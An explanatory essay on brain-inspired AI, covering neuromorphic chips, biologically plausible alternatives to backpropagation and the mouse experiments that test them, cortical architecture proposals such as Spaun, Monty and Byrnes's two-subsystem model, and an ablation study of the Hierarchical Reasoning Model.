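In Marr's terms, these chips change the physical device but not the computation. A graphics processor could run any procedure that a digital neuromorphic chip runs, given more time or electricity. If someone had a design for general intelligence that needed too much computing power to run, efficient hardware might make it practical. Nobody has such a design based on the brain, and counts of neurons per watt measure progress on hardware efficiency, the part of the problem that engineers already understand. Intel likens Hala Point's neuron count to that of an owl's brain, but the machine can't do what an owl does, because nobody knows how to connect and adjust a billion model neurons to produce behavior such as hunting.

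Greater efficiency doesn't favour the brain-based route in particular, either. NorthPole runs ordinary neural networks, and SpikingBrain began as an effort to make an ordinary language model more efficient. Such gains help whoever has algorithms worth running at scale, which at present means people on the machine-learning route.

Hardware may also matter indirectly, by influencing which ideas researchers try. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2020 that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available machines, and called this the hardware lottery. Graphics processors are best at dense arithmetic in large batches. They run sparse networks full of feedback loops badly, so researchers try fewer such networks and could have missed a good brain-like algorithm. The argument is serious, but the existing evidence can't settle it. Researchers have had million-neuron chips since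 2014 without finding an ability on them that ordinary networks lack, which counts somewhat against it. But they have had very few of those chips, and far less money and time than deep learning researchers. A spiking network that learned some task much better than an ordinary one of the same size, with the same data, would be real evidence for the argument. NeuronSpark's results may show faster early learning, but they come from a single run without matched data.

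A brain also learns with the same tissue and small power supply that it uses for everything else, whereas the spiking language models were trained on conventional graphics processors. Zhao and colleagues used eight H100s. The first version of SpikingBrain was trained on hundreds of processors from the Chinese firm MetaX, and the second on Nvidia's A100s. In each case, a neuromorphic chip would run the model only after backpropagation had set the weights.

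## How brains may learn, compared with backpropagation

Each synapse in a brain has to change using only the signals that reach it, because there is no separate processor to calculate the change. When a tennis player hits the ball into the net, a vast number of synapses have just been active, but only some of them contributed to the mistake. The credit assignment problem is working out which connections caused an error or a success, and so which to change. Backpropagation solves this problem for artificial networks, but nobody knows how brains solve it or whether their solution is better.

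### Credit assignment in a three-layer network

Take a network with three layers of weights, W₁, W₂ and W₃, that turns an input x into an output y:

h₁ = f(W₁x), h₂ = f(W₂h₁), y = W₃h₂

If the correct output is t, backpropagation computes an error δ for every unit, starting at the output and working backwards:

δ₃ = y − t
δ₂ = f′ × W₃ᵀδ₃
δ₁ = f′ × W₂ᵀδ₂

Each weight then changes by −η times the error of the unit it feeds, multiplied by the activity of the unit it comes from, where η is a small learning rate. Here f′ is the slope of f at each unit, and the raised T means the errors travel through the same weights in reverse.

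Suppose each layer has a single unit, f leaves its input unchanged, the input is 1 and the weights are 0.5, 2 and −1. The units take the values 0.5, 1 and −1. If the target is −0.6, the output error is −0.4. Passing this back through the weight of −1 gives an error of 0.4 at the second unit, and then through the weight of 2 gives 0.8 at the first. With η = 0.1, the weights become 0.42, 1.98 and −0.96, and the output moves to about −0.80, which halves the error. Reducing the error required lowering the first weight, but with the same output error and a third weight of +1, it would have required raising it, and nothing at the first synapse indicates which case applies.

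*Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues, 2018) reviews the reasons to doubt that brain tissue could carry out backpropagation, some of which date from the late 1980s. First, most synapses carry signals one way, so the errors would need a second set of connections whose strengths match the forward ones and stay matched as they change. Second, the errors must travel back without disturbing the activity they are meant to correct. Artificial networks send them back in a separate phase. Cortex has plenty of feedback connections, but they alter the activity of the cells they reach, and Bartunov and colleagues knew of no evidence that straightforwardly supports distinct phases. Third, errors can be positive or negative, but a cell can't fire fewer than zero spikes. Bartunov and colleagues consider this objection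 weaker than the other two.

### The candidate rules

The oldest candidate has no error signal. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a connection strengthens when one cell repeatedly helps to fire another. Modellers write this as Δw = η x y, where x is the sending cell's activity and y the receiving cell's. Later experiments showed that the order of the spikes matters, which led to spike-timing-dependent plasticity:

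Δw = A₊ e^(−Δt/τ) if the sending cell fires first
Δw = −A₋ e^(−Δt/τ) if the receiving cell fires first

Here Δt is the time between the spikes, and A₊ and A₋ set the largest possible changes. With τ at 20 ms, two spikes 10 ms apart produce about 61% of the maximum change, and two spikes 60 ms apart produce 5%. These rules use only information available at the synapse, but they ignore whether the network's answer was right. In the example above, the first weight needs to fall, but Hebb's rule would raise it because the activity on both sides of it is positive. Multiplying the change by a reward signal such as dopamine makes learning depend on success or failure, but every synapse then receives the same reward signal.

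Feedback alignment keeps backpropagation's errors but sends them back through fixed random weights B, so that δ₂ = f′ × Bδ₃. The random feedback leaves its pattern in the hidden units' activity. The forward weights change in proportion to that activity, so they gradually come to resemble B, and the feedback ends up pointing in roughly the right direction. The method still needs signed errors and a separate path to carry them back.

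In target propagation, the feedback carries desired activities instead of errors. A second set of connections learns a function g that approximately undoes each layer, and the target for layer k is

target(hₖ) = hₖ + g(target(hₖ₊₁)) − g(hₖ₊₁)

Each layer then adjusts its own weights to bring its activity closer to its target. The last two terms cancel when the layer above already matches its target, so an imperfect inverse does less harm.

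Predictive coding gives every unit an error relative to what its neighbours predict. As a theory of cortex, it usually has higher areas predicting the activity of lower ones. The networks that engineers train run the predictions from input to output, so the error of layer k is εₖ = hₖ − f(Wₖhₖ₋₁). The training program holds the input and the correct output fixed, lets the layers between them settle wherever the sum of squared errors is smallest, and only then changes the weights:

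ΔWₖ = η (f′ × εₖ) hₖ₋₁ᵀ

In the one-unit example, holding the output at −0.6 makes the two middle units settle at about 0.37 and 0.67 instead of 0.5 and 1. The remaining errors are about −0.13, −0.07 and 0.07. Backpropagation's errors, with their signs reversed to give the direction of correction, are −0.8, −0.4 and 0.4. Predictive coding produces the same pattern at a sixth of the size, using only the pull between neighbouring layers. However, the pull from the layer above again passes through Wᵀ, so the standard version still needs matching weights. The evidence that cortex works this way is also thin. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a research roadmap from a National Science Foundation workshop, call predictive coding influential but say the direct neurophysiological evidence is still contested.

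Equilibrium propagation, which Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio introduced in 2017, applies to any system that settles into a low-energy state. The system first settles with only the input applied. Then a weak force of strength β nudges the output towards the target, and the system settles again. If symmetric connections link the units, the rule is

Δwᵢⱼ = (η/β)(hᵢhⱼ after the nudge − hᵢhⱼ before it)

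This is Hebb's rule in the nudged state minus Hebb's rule in the free state. As β approaches zero, the result approaches the change that backpropagation would make. No unit has to transmit an error, but the system has to go through two phases and compare them.

Dendritic models would remove the phases. Pyramidal cells, the main excitatory cells of cortex, have basal dendrites near the cell body, where signals from earlier stages mostly arrive, and an apical dendrite that reaches towards the brain's surface and receives feedback. If the error sits in the apical dendrite, it need not interfere with the forward signal. A simplified rule is

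Δw = η (a − â) x

where x is the input at a basal synapse, a is the feedback reaching the apical dendrite and â is the part of it that local inhibitory cells have learned to cancel. The difference can have either sign because it is a voltage, not a count of spikes. Bartunov and colleagues cite a model of this type by João Sacramento and colleagues as an exception among algorithms that otherwise nearly all need two phases.

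| Rule | Matching backward weights | Separate phases | How it represents errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backpropagation | Needed | Needed | Signed, on their own path |
| Spike-timing plasticity | Not needed | Not needed | No errors |
| Feedback alignment | Not needed | Needed | Signed, on their own path |
| Target propagation | Not needed | Needed | Distance from a target activity |
| Predictive coding | Needed in standard form | Needed | Signed, at each unit |
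| Equilibrium propagation | Needed in standard form | Needed | Change in activity after a nudge |
| Dendritic errors | Depends on the model | Not needed in some models | Voltage in the apical dendrite |

### From handwritten digits to ImageNet

A rule that could explain human learning has to work on hard problems and be consistent with biology. Before 2018, researchers had tested most of these rules on little more than MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that even weak methods classify well. Bartunov and colleagues tested feedback alignment and several kinds of target propagation on MNIST, on small colour photographs in ten categories, and on ImageNet. They avoided convolution because it requires many units to have identical weights, and there is no evidence that neurons keep their synapses identical.

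Some of the rules came close to backpropagation on the two easier sets but did much worse than it on ImageNet. An answer there counted as wrong only if the right class was missing from the network's five best guesses. By that measure, backpropagation had an error rate of 49.1%, feedback alignment 82.5% and the best version of target propagation 94.6%. Random guessing would give 99.5%. Bartunov and colleagues had chosen network designs to suit target propagation, so its poor result wasn't due to a design that favoured backpropagation. But they warned that engineers had spent years tuning networks for backpropagation and that similar effort might help the alternatives.

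Within months, *Biologically-plausible learning algorithms can scale to large datasets* (2018) reported accuracy approaching backpropagation's on ImageNet, using feedback weights that matched the forward weights in sign but not in size. As the one-unit example shows, a feedback weight of the wrong size makes a step too long or too short, but one with the wrong sign changes the weights behind it in the wrong direction. Brains would still need a way to keep the signs matched.

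Predictive coding had a different problem, which was that it worked poorly in deep networks. Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025), in *μPC*, traced this to two causes. First, as a network gets deeper, the energy that its units minimise comes to resemble a long, narrow valley, steep across and almost flat along the bottom. The units must take steps small enough for the steep direction, so they need a great many to move along the flat one. Second, the starting activity shrinks or grows from layer to layer. A signal that grows by 10% a layer is about 200,000 times its original size after 128 layers.

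Innocenti and colleagues fixed only the growth. In a network 512 units wide and 128 layers deep, their method multiplies what each hidden layer adds by about 1/256 and passes the rest of the signal through unchanged. The network reached about 98% accuracy on MNIST after five passes through the data, and about 89% on a similar set of clothing pictures in fewer than 15. By their account, nobody had trained a network that deep with a local rule before. Neither task needs nearly that many layers, so the advance is in keeping training stable at that depth rather than in what the network can do. Innocenti and colleagues also proved that in very wide linear networks, predictive coding computes the same weight changes as backpropagation. Their deep networks moved away from this equivalence during training but still learned, and the researchers couldn't fully explain why.

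Qi, Forasassi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks*, trained a predictive coding network with 15 hidden layers on a harder set of pictures, Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 small pictures in 200 classes. Its results were close to those of backpropagation. Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, then trained a ten-layer predictive coding network on full-size ImageNet. They let the network settle twice, once with its output nudged slightly towards the right answer and once slightly away from it, and used the difference to change the weights. The top-five error was 13.2%, compared with 12.2% for the same network trained with backpropagation and 15.3% for Krizhevsky's winning network of 2012. A version that needs only one settled state per picture, with the direction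 of the nudge chosen at random, had an error of 14.0%.

Feedback alignment was 33 percentage points behind backpropagation in 2018, and equilibrium propagation was one point behind in 2026. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Kerjan and colleagues used convolution, which relies on the shared weights that Bartunov and colleagues had ruled out. Kerjan and colleagues simulated their network on graphics processors, and they say it's unclear whether a physical network could settle efficiently. In their smaller experiments, the network did best with about as many settling steps as layers. A visual system that has to recognise a predator quickly may not have time for those steps.

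The result is still important because it shows that comparing two settled states can yield weight changes good enough for a hard task. The method works because its weight changes match those of backpropagation when the nudge is weak enough, so Kerjan and colleagues have shown that a different mechanism can carry out nearly the same calculation.

### Looking for the error signal in cortex

Experiments must determine whether cortex carries out such a calculation, but neuroscientists usually can't tell what a given neuron's error would be. When a mouse learns to press a lever, for example, no one knows whether a particular neuron should have fired more or less.

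Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, got round this by deciding themselves what each neuron should do. They picked two intermingled groups of four or five pyramidal cells in each mouse's retrosplenial cortex, an area towards the back of the brain. A computer rotated a striped pattern on a screen according to the average activity of one group minus that of the other, and the mouse got a reward when the pattern reached a target angle. More activity in one group therefore reduced the error, while more activity in the other increased it. All six mice learned the task, mainly by quietening the cells that increased the error.

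Meanwhile, a microscope recorded calcium signals from two places on each cell, one near the cell body and one further out along the apical dendrite. The two signals usually rose together, but not always in proportion. Francioni and colleagues fitted a line that predicted the dendritic signal from the one near the body, then studied how the measured signal differed from the prediction. When the error was shrinking, the dendrites of helpful cells were more active than predicted and those of unhelpful cells were less active. When the error was growing, the pattern reversed. This held in all six mice. If every cell had received the same teaching signal, the differences should have followed the same pattern in both groups.

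The researchers then used light to switch on inhibitory cells that act on the apical dendrites. The opposing signals disappeared, and the mice no longer learned properly. *Nature* published the study in February 2026. In MIT's account, Mark Harnett, who led the team, calls it the first biological evidence that the cortex learns from neuron-specific signals.

The signals are weak, though. About 20% of 466 neurons had leftover activity that the surrounding cells could predict reliably. For events in those neurons, a program guessed correctly 61% of the time whether the event was larger or smaller than expected, against 50% by chance. Using the leftover signals across the whole population, it predicted correctly 57% of the time, before the outcome, whether a trial would succeed. The signals also followed the rate at which the error was changing, whereas textbook backpropagation uses the error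 itself. Francioni and colleagues didn't measure changes at synapses, and they say it is still unclear how much the dendritic activity teaches the cell and how much it is part of the cell's ongoing computation. Silencing the dendrites could have impaired learning in either case.

This experiment also doesn't establish that the brain can do the hard part of credit assignment, which is getting a useful error to cells several steps from the output. The chosen cells drove the screen directly, so they correspond to the three-layer example's output units, where credit assignment is easy. Cells outside the two groups showed similar opposing signals when their activity correlated with that of one group or the other. This correlation is suggestive, but it doesn't establish a backward path.

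Error signals are less surprising in the cerebellum, where theorists have long thought that climbing fibres, a special kind of input, correct the cells they reach. *Cerebellar involvement in an evidence-accumulation decision-making task* reports that 82% of the recorded Purkinje cells, the cerebellum's large output cells, were more active on average after errors than after rewards. The cortical result is unusual because neighbouring cells received opposite signals according to their role.

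The other major recent experiment, reported in *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning* (Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama, 2025), followed individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice. The mice spent two weeks learning to press a lever when they heard a tone, for which they received a drink of water, according to *Different parts of the same neuron learn in different ways, study finds* (Dolan, 2025). One fluorescent sensor showed when a synapse received a chemical signal, and another showed the cell's own activity.

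Synapses on the basal dendrites strengthened if they were active when the cell fired, as Hebb's rule predicts. Synapses on the apical dendrites strengthened if they were active together with their neighbours, whether or not the cell fired. When Wright and colleagues blocked the cells from firing, basal synapses strengthened less and apical ones were unaffected. Biologists say that a spike "backpropagates" when it travels from the cell body back into the dendrites. *Voltage dynamics of cortical dendrites in vivo* (Wong-Campos, Park and colleagues, 2026) lists these spikes among the contributors to plasticity. They are unrelated to the backpropagation algorithm because they carry no error signal.

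Other work also suggests that location on the neuron matters. Godenzini, Shai and Palmer (2022), in *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity*, found that after mice learned to fear a sound, responses to it grew in the outermost apical branches but not in the basal ones. In *Plasticity of olfactory bulb inputs mediated by dendritic NMDA-spikes*, a study of smell cortex in rodents, pairing inputs with spikes in the standard way did not significantly change the strength of distant synapses (105% of the original), though this result comes from only three experiments.

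The lever experiment makes a single learning rule for the whole cell much less likely. It doesn't explain how a synapse that helped cause a mistake comes to weaken, because neither of the two rules depends on success or failure. Komiyama says in UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns* that the experiment "fundamentally changes" our understanding of how the brain solves credit assignment, which seems too strong. The evidence covers one type of neuron in one area, and Daniel Tornero, a neuroscientist who commented for Science Media Centre Spain's *Synapses in individual neurons do not follow a single strategy during learning* (2025), called the work descriptive and cautioned that human brains may differ.

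### Does the brain have a better rule?

If the brain approximates backpropagation, engineers already have the exact version. They might then learn from neuroscience how to train networks on cheaper hardware, but they would learn little about what to compute. The scaling results favour this view, since the learning rules that do well on ImageNet are those whose weight changes come closest to backpropagation's. The opposing signals in mouse dendrites fit this view and others equally well because, as Francioni and colleagues note, target propagation and modern reinforcement learning also send a separate signal to each unit. Almost any efficient way of training a large network probably would.

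The main reason to suspect that brains have a better way of learning is that people need so little data. By common estimates, a child hears fewer than 100 million words before adolescence. Pythia-1B, the small language model that NeuronSpark's builders used for comparison, was trained on 300 billion tokens, some two thousand times as much, yet it uses language far less well than a ten-year-old. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, an earlier report on the same workshop, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) ask what AI could learn from infants, who acquire language efficiently from limited data. Zador and colleagues include inefficient use of data among the gaps in AI that they think larger models alone are unlikely to close.

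The learning rule is only one possible cause of this two-thousandfold gap. A child's brain begins with structure that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, whereas a language model begins with random weights. Children also see and touch the things people are talking about, choose what to explore and get replies, none of which is included in a word count. A trained language model can often pick up a new pattern from a few examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. It may be fairer to compare training with evolution and childhood together, in which case the gap is very weak evidence about how synapses learn.

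Kerjan and colleagues ran a better test, keeping the network and the data fixed and changing only the learning rule. On small photographs in 100 classes, the learning curves for equilibrium propagation and backpropagation had nearly the same shape. Equilibrium propagation, the biologically motivated rule, needed no fewer examples. This counts against the hope that any brain-like rule will bring human-like efficiency. It doesn't count against rules designed to differ from backpropagation, because equilibrium propagation aims to reproduce backpropagation's results.

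Some candidate explanations of how brains learn depart from backpropagation. *Transient boosting of action potential backpropagation for few-shot temporal pattern learning* models a neuron that uses a Hebbian rule to learn patterns in time from a few presentations. The model leaves out the apical dendrite, so it can't combine sensory input with feedback. SyNergy's *How dendrites help neural circuits learn without forgetting* (2026) describes a model in which inhibitory cells control which dendrites may change, so that new learning doesn't overwrite old. Ordinary networks are bad at preserving old learning, and have to be retrained on old examples when they forget.

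Yuhang Song, Rafal Bogacz and colleagues have made perhaps the most direct case for a learning rule better than backpropagation. They argue that letting activity settle before the weights change, as predictive coding does, is an advantage because each weight's change then takes account of the coming changes to the others. In their simulations, such networks disturbed earlier learning less than backpropagation did and learned better from small amounts of data. The networks were small, however. The version of predictive coding that Kerjan and colleagues applied to ImageNet uses nudges so weak that activity hardly moves before the weights change, which removes most of the difference Song and colleagues relied on.

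## Proposals to copy the brain's overall design

Brains also have an overall design, in which some parts learn, others supply the signals they learn from, and fixed pathways connect them all. Several researchers think a working AI needs only this design and the main learning algorithms from the brain. A builder could then ignore ion channels, most differences between individual cells and any particular person's exact wiring. In Marr's terms, the builder would copy the brain's algorithms but not their physical implementation.

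How hard it would be to copy the brain's design depends mostly on the neocortex, the folded outer sheet that people use for perception, language and planning. Jeff Hawkins, a computer entrepreneur turned brain theorist, says on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* that it makes up about 75% of the brain and is a single, very repetitive circuit. If that is right, someone who worked out one patch of it would understand most of the rest. But one well-known map divides the human cortex into 180 areas, and if each ran its own algorithm, each would have to be worked out separately.

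### Is the cortex the same everywhere?

The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed in the 1970s that all of the neocortex does basically the same thing. Most of it has six layers of cells, and neuroscientists have drawn a standard wiring diagram, the canonical microcircuit, that they assume repeats across areas and species. In the diagram described in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, signals from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, arrive in layer 4, which passes them up to layers 2 and 3. Those layers exchange signals with layer 5, which sends its output to layer 6 and to regions below the cortex. Researchers have since mapped small pieces of mouse cortex synapse by synapse, and *Neural architectures in the light of comparative connectomics* describes the many similarities between areas as enormous support for the idea.

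But the diagram comes from the primary visual cortex of cats. Beul and Hilgetag (2015), in *Towards a "canonical" agranular cortical microcircuit*, object that this area is perhaps the most extreme in the whole cortex, with very dense cells in sharply separated layers. Other areas differ from it by degrees, and some lack layer 4 altogether, so a circuit that starts in layer 4 can't fully describe them. Even *An Attempt at a Unified Theory of the Neocortical Microcircuit*, which argues for a common circuit, covers only sensory cortex, because there is meaningful evidence that frontal cortex performs different computations.

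Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, takes the gradual variation as evidence *for* a common algorithm. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, he points out that nobody could turn one program into an unrelated one in small steps and keep it useful at every step. But an engineer can gradually shrink part of a neural network without stopping it from learning. So the differences between areas may be more like different settings of one algorithm. The argument is reasonable, but a smooth change in anatomy doesn't guarantee a smooth change in what the tissue computes.

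In the most famous experiment on the question, Mriganka Sur and colleagues diverted fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the part of the thalamus that normally relays sound, so that the auditory cortex received visual signals as it developed. Makin and Krakauer (2023) review the results in *Against cortical reorganisation*. In the adult animals, the auditory cortex had patches of cells that responded most strongly to edges at particular angles, as visual cortex does, and its sideways connections had come to resemble those of visual cortex. The ferrets could tell a light from a sound using the rewired pathway, and when the researchers destroyed the auditory cortex, the animals mostly stopped detecting the light.

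Makin and Krakauer reply that the ferrets only had to detect a light, which doesn't require the new sensitivity to angles. The rewired animals' vision was also poor, according to *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness*. Primary auditory cortex already resembles primary visual cortex, and nobody knows what would have happened if the fibres had gone to the prefrontal cortex. Makin and Krakauer agree with the original investigators that primary sensory areas probably perform similar operations on whatever input they get. Their view counts against the idea that cortex can take on any function, but it supports the idea of a shared algorithm, at least among the primary sensory areas.

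Blind people who read Braille provide the main human evidence. Their visual cortex is active as they read, and *Massive cortical reorganization in sighted Braille readers* notes that damage there impairs their reading. In one experiment, magnetic pulses over the back of the head doubled their errors. Makin and Krakauer find that result suspicious, because pulses over the touch area for the reading hand, which should matter at least as much, did less harm. Sighted people who learn Braille also activate the visual area for written words when they read by touch, so the effect isn't limited to blind people. An area that responds to the sight of bodies in sighted people responds to their shape by touch in blind people. In these cases the area seems to perform the same function with input from another sense.

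Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, accept Makin and Krakauer's strict definition of reorganisation but doubt that strengthening existing connections can explain everything. In people blind from birth, the visual cortex also responds to spoken sentences and arithmetic, and it responds more strongly when the grammar is more complex or the arithmetic is harder. These functions are very different from anything it does in sighted people. Both sides agree that an area's connections constrain what it ends up doing.

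The evidence favours a family of related circuits whose roles depend heavily on what they connect to, and is far from showing that they all use a single algorithm. A builder would therefore need the brain's large-scale wiring plan as well as its learning rule.

### Spaun

Chris Eliasmith and colleagues at the University of Waterloo made one of the most complete attempts to build such a plan. Spaun, which they presented in 2012, is a simulated brain of 2.5 million spiking neurons with one eye and one arm. It receives a sequence of images, mostly digits, and writes its answers with the arm. The first images specify which of eight tasks to do: copy a digit, recognise one, learn which of several options brings the most reward, repeat a list, count, answer a question about a list, complete a pattern, or fill in the last cell of a simple reasoning puzzle.

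Eliasmith, Bekolay and colleagues (2015), in *Spaun*, divide the network into groups of neurons with different functions, such as visual input, working memory, action selection and motor output. The visual groups compress an image into a vector, a list of numbers that stands for, say, the digit 5. The firing of a whole population of neurons represents the vector. To store a list, Spaun has to record which digit came in which place, so it combines the vector for each position with the vector for its digit by an operation called circular convolution:

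(a ⊛ b)ₖ = Σⱼ aⱼ bₖ₋ⱼ

where the subscripts wrap round at the end of the list. The sequence 0 1 5 becomes a single vector:

M = first ⊛ zero + second ⊛ one + third ⊛ five

To find the second digit, Spaun convolves M with an approximate inverse of "second". The result is a noisy version of the vector for the digit one, and another group of neurons replaces it with the closest stored digit vector. Longer lists produce more noise and so more mistakes.

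Spaun uses the same arithmetic to solve the reasoning puzzle. Given the rows 1, 11, 111 and 4, 44, 444, it works out the vectors that transform each cell into the next, averages them and applies the average to the last row, 5, 55, to get 555. A model of the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help select actions, controls the order of the steps. It repeatedly compares the contents of working memory with the conditions of a set of rules and opens the pathways specified by the best-matching rule.

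Spaun recognised about 94% of handwritten digits it had not seen before, compared with about 98% for people, and took roughly 0.4 seconds for each step in counting, which is within the human range. These results show that spiking neurons in a roughly brain-like layout can manipulate symbols. But Eliasmith's team wrote the rules and calculated most of the connections in advance, so Spaun is a good model of how a brain might organise a task it already knows, but much less informative about how a brain learns one. According to SciTechDaily, a science news site, Spaun couldn't learn completely new tasks, knew only the ten numerals and a few symbols, and took hours to simulate one second. A 2018 successor by Eliasmith's student Xuan Choo had 6.6 million neurons and could follow instructions for tasks that nobody had built in, though still within the same narrow domain of digits.

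### Thousand Brains and Monty

Hawkins starts from learning instead. His Thousand Brains theory holds that the cortex consists of many thousands of columns, small vertical units that run through all its layers, and that each column learns whole objects on its own. A column that receives input from a fingertip learns a coffee cup by recording what the finger feels at each place on the cup as it moves. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes a software version of the column, called a learning module, and Monty, the first system built from these modules.

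Each module receives a feature, such as a colour or a curved surface, together with its position and orientation. The module keeps several hypotheses about which object it is sensing, where on the object the sensor is, and which way the object faces. When the sensor moves by a distance d, each hypothesis updates its position x on the object:

x ← x + R d

where R is a rotation that translates the movement into the object's own coordinates. The module then looks up what its stored model has at the new position. If the sensor finds the same feature, the hypothesis gains evidence; if not, it loses some.

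Suppose one module's sensor has touched a curved side, which could belong to a cup or a bowl, while another's has touched a flat rim and a handle, which could belong to a cup or a jug. The modules exchange votes, and the cup gets the most support. All the modules use the same message format, so a module for touch can vote with one for vision. Monty outputs an object and its orientation, along with suggestions about where to move the sensor next.

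*Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) tested Monty on recognising household objects. Monty recognised them robustly, and it needed fewer observations when its modules voted and when it chose its movements deliberately. It also learned new objects continually with little computation, which makes sense because a module learns by adding points to a stored model rather than by readjusting weights that other objects also depend on.

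These abilities are useful for a robot, but recognising a cup is far from general intelligence. The project plans to use the same modules for abstract ideas, but Monty has no measured results on language, mathematics or long-range planning. *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* also says that cortex has no discrete boundaries at the scale where columns should be. This is a problem for Thousand Brains as a theory of the cortex, though it needn't stop Monty from working.

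### Byrnes's two-part brain

Neither Spaun nor Monty has drives of its own, because their builders chose the tasks. Byrnes's proposal is mainly about where drives come from. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem makes up over 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, the striatum beneath it and the cerebellum. It "learns from scratch", by which Byrnes means that its outputs are useless to the animal until it has learned something. The steering subsystem, chiefly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, works from birth.

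The learning subsystem and the steering subsystem both receive information from the senses. The learning subsystem builds a model of the world and uses it to propose thoughts and plans. The steering subsystem runs its own crude detectors for things like faces, sudden movement and pain, sends out rewards and other training signals, and triggers reflexes. The resulting behaviour is partly innate and partly planned.

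The difficulty is that the genes can't know what anyone will learn. A scientist may feel ashamed of a mistake in front of an admired colleague, but the hypothalamus has no concept of a colleague. In Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience*, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone explains Byrnes's solution, a set of circuits called Thought Assessors that learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. A minimal version would work like this:

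p = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ
Δwᵢ = η (s − p) xᵢ

Here each x is the activity of some learned pattern, p is the prediction and s is the signal that the steering subsystem actually sends. In Marblestone's example, a baby laughs when it detects a little danger but is basically safe, as in tickling. If a friend's teasing later sets off the same response, the weight from "teasing" to the laughter predictor grows. If s is 1 and η is 0.2, the weight rises from 0 to 0.67 over five occasions. The learned concept can then trigger the innate response by itself, although no gene specifies teasing.

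Some findings fit the scheme. A 2023 study led by Fei Chen found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as we would expect if evolution put its detailed instructions there and left the cortex generic. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to a different compartment of their main learning centre, so they at least have many separate training signals. But neither finding tests the Thought Assessors directly, and Marblestone says the theory is far from validated in its details. Nobody has built a complete AI on this plan, so there are no performance figures. Byrnes deliberately says little about the learning algorithms, partly on safety grounds.

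### A brain-inspired design under test

One recent design did get a thorough test. Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, an AI lab in Singapore, published *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), about a network with only 27 million parameters. They modelled it on the brain's use of several levels and timescales. A slow module H handles the plan and a fast module L handles the details:

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x)
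z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

Here x is the puzzle and each z is the internal state of a module. L updates twice for every update of H. After a short run of updates, the model produces an answer and a score for whether to stop. If it continues, it starts another run from where it left off, so there is also an outer loop around the two modules.

The model attracted a lot of attention for scoring 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few before-and-after examples and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, then checked the result and removed or replaced parts of the system to see which ones mattered. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a score of 32% on hidden puzzles, which is impressive for such a small model, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The table shows the effects of the changes to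 the system.

| Change | Effect on ARC-AGI-1 |
| --- | --- |
| Replace both modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Within about 5 points of the original |
| Allow one round of refinement instead of none | Up 13 points |
| Allow eight passes through the outer loop instead of one | Score doubles |
| Train only on the puzzles used in the evaluation | 31% instead of 41% |
| Use 30 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Within 4% of the best score |

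The hierarchy, the part that came from the brain, contributed little. The hierarchical model had a small lead over the transformer, but some of that may be because it used more computation, and the transformer's settings hadn't been tuned. Most of the gain came from training the model to refine its own answers. An earlier design, the Universal Transformer, already had a similar loop.

The model also learned less general reasoning than its score suggests. When it answers a puzzle, it gets only the new grid and an identification code, without the worked examples. It must have learned during training which rule goes with that code, though the training data didn't include the correct answers. It can't attempt a puzzle whose code wasn't in its training data, so it works more like a program fitted to these particular puzzles than like a person solving a new one.

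The Tiny Recursive Model then did better with a simpler design, a single small network in place of the two modules. ARC Prize reports that it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2 with 7 million parameters. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) likewise attributes the gains mainly to recurrence, the repeated use of the same network. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) shows that the smaller model still relies on puzzle codes. We could call recurrence brain-like too, because brains are full of recurrent loops, but we can say that of almost any successful feature after the fact. Only an experiment like ARC Prize's can show whether the feature borrowed from the brain is responsible for the gains.

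### Who pays for brain-based AI

Philanthropy and venture capital both fund this kind of work. The Gates Foundation has helped fund the Thousand Brains Project, which began at Hawkins's company Numenta and is now an independent non-profit. The project has demonstrated the object recognition described above and released Monty's code. The Astera Institute, a non-profit founded by the software entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, employs Byrnes and has a neuroscience programme under Doris Tsao, known for working out how monkeys' brains represent faces. Astera's contribution to AI so far has been mostly theoretical.

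Private investors have put larger sums into looser versions of the idea. Flapping Airplanes, an American start-up, announced $180 million in funding in January 2026 to look for ways to train AI on far less data. Its founders treat the brain as proof that this is possible but don't propose to copy it closely. Sapient has the best-known benchmark result of any of these groups, but outside researchers found that the brain-inspired part of its design contributed little to that result.

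### Is building easier than understanding?

Many neuroscientists expect that understanding the brain will take centuries. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes thinks they may be right, but that AI won't have to wait. He begins with a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved by computer in 1996. It did a job that seemed impossible with only 37 logic gates, apparently by exploiting stray electrical effects. It also behaved differently on supposedly identical chips. Evolution had far longer to find such tricks in neurons.

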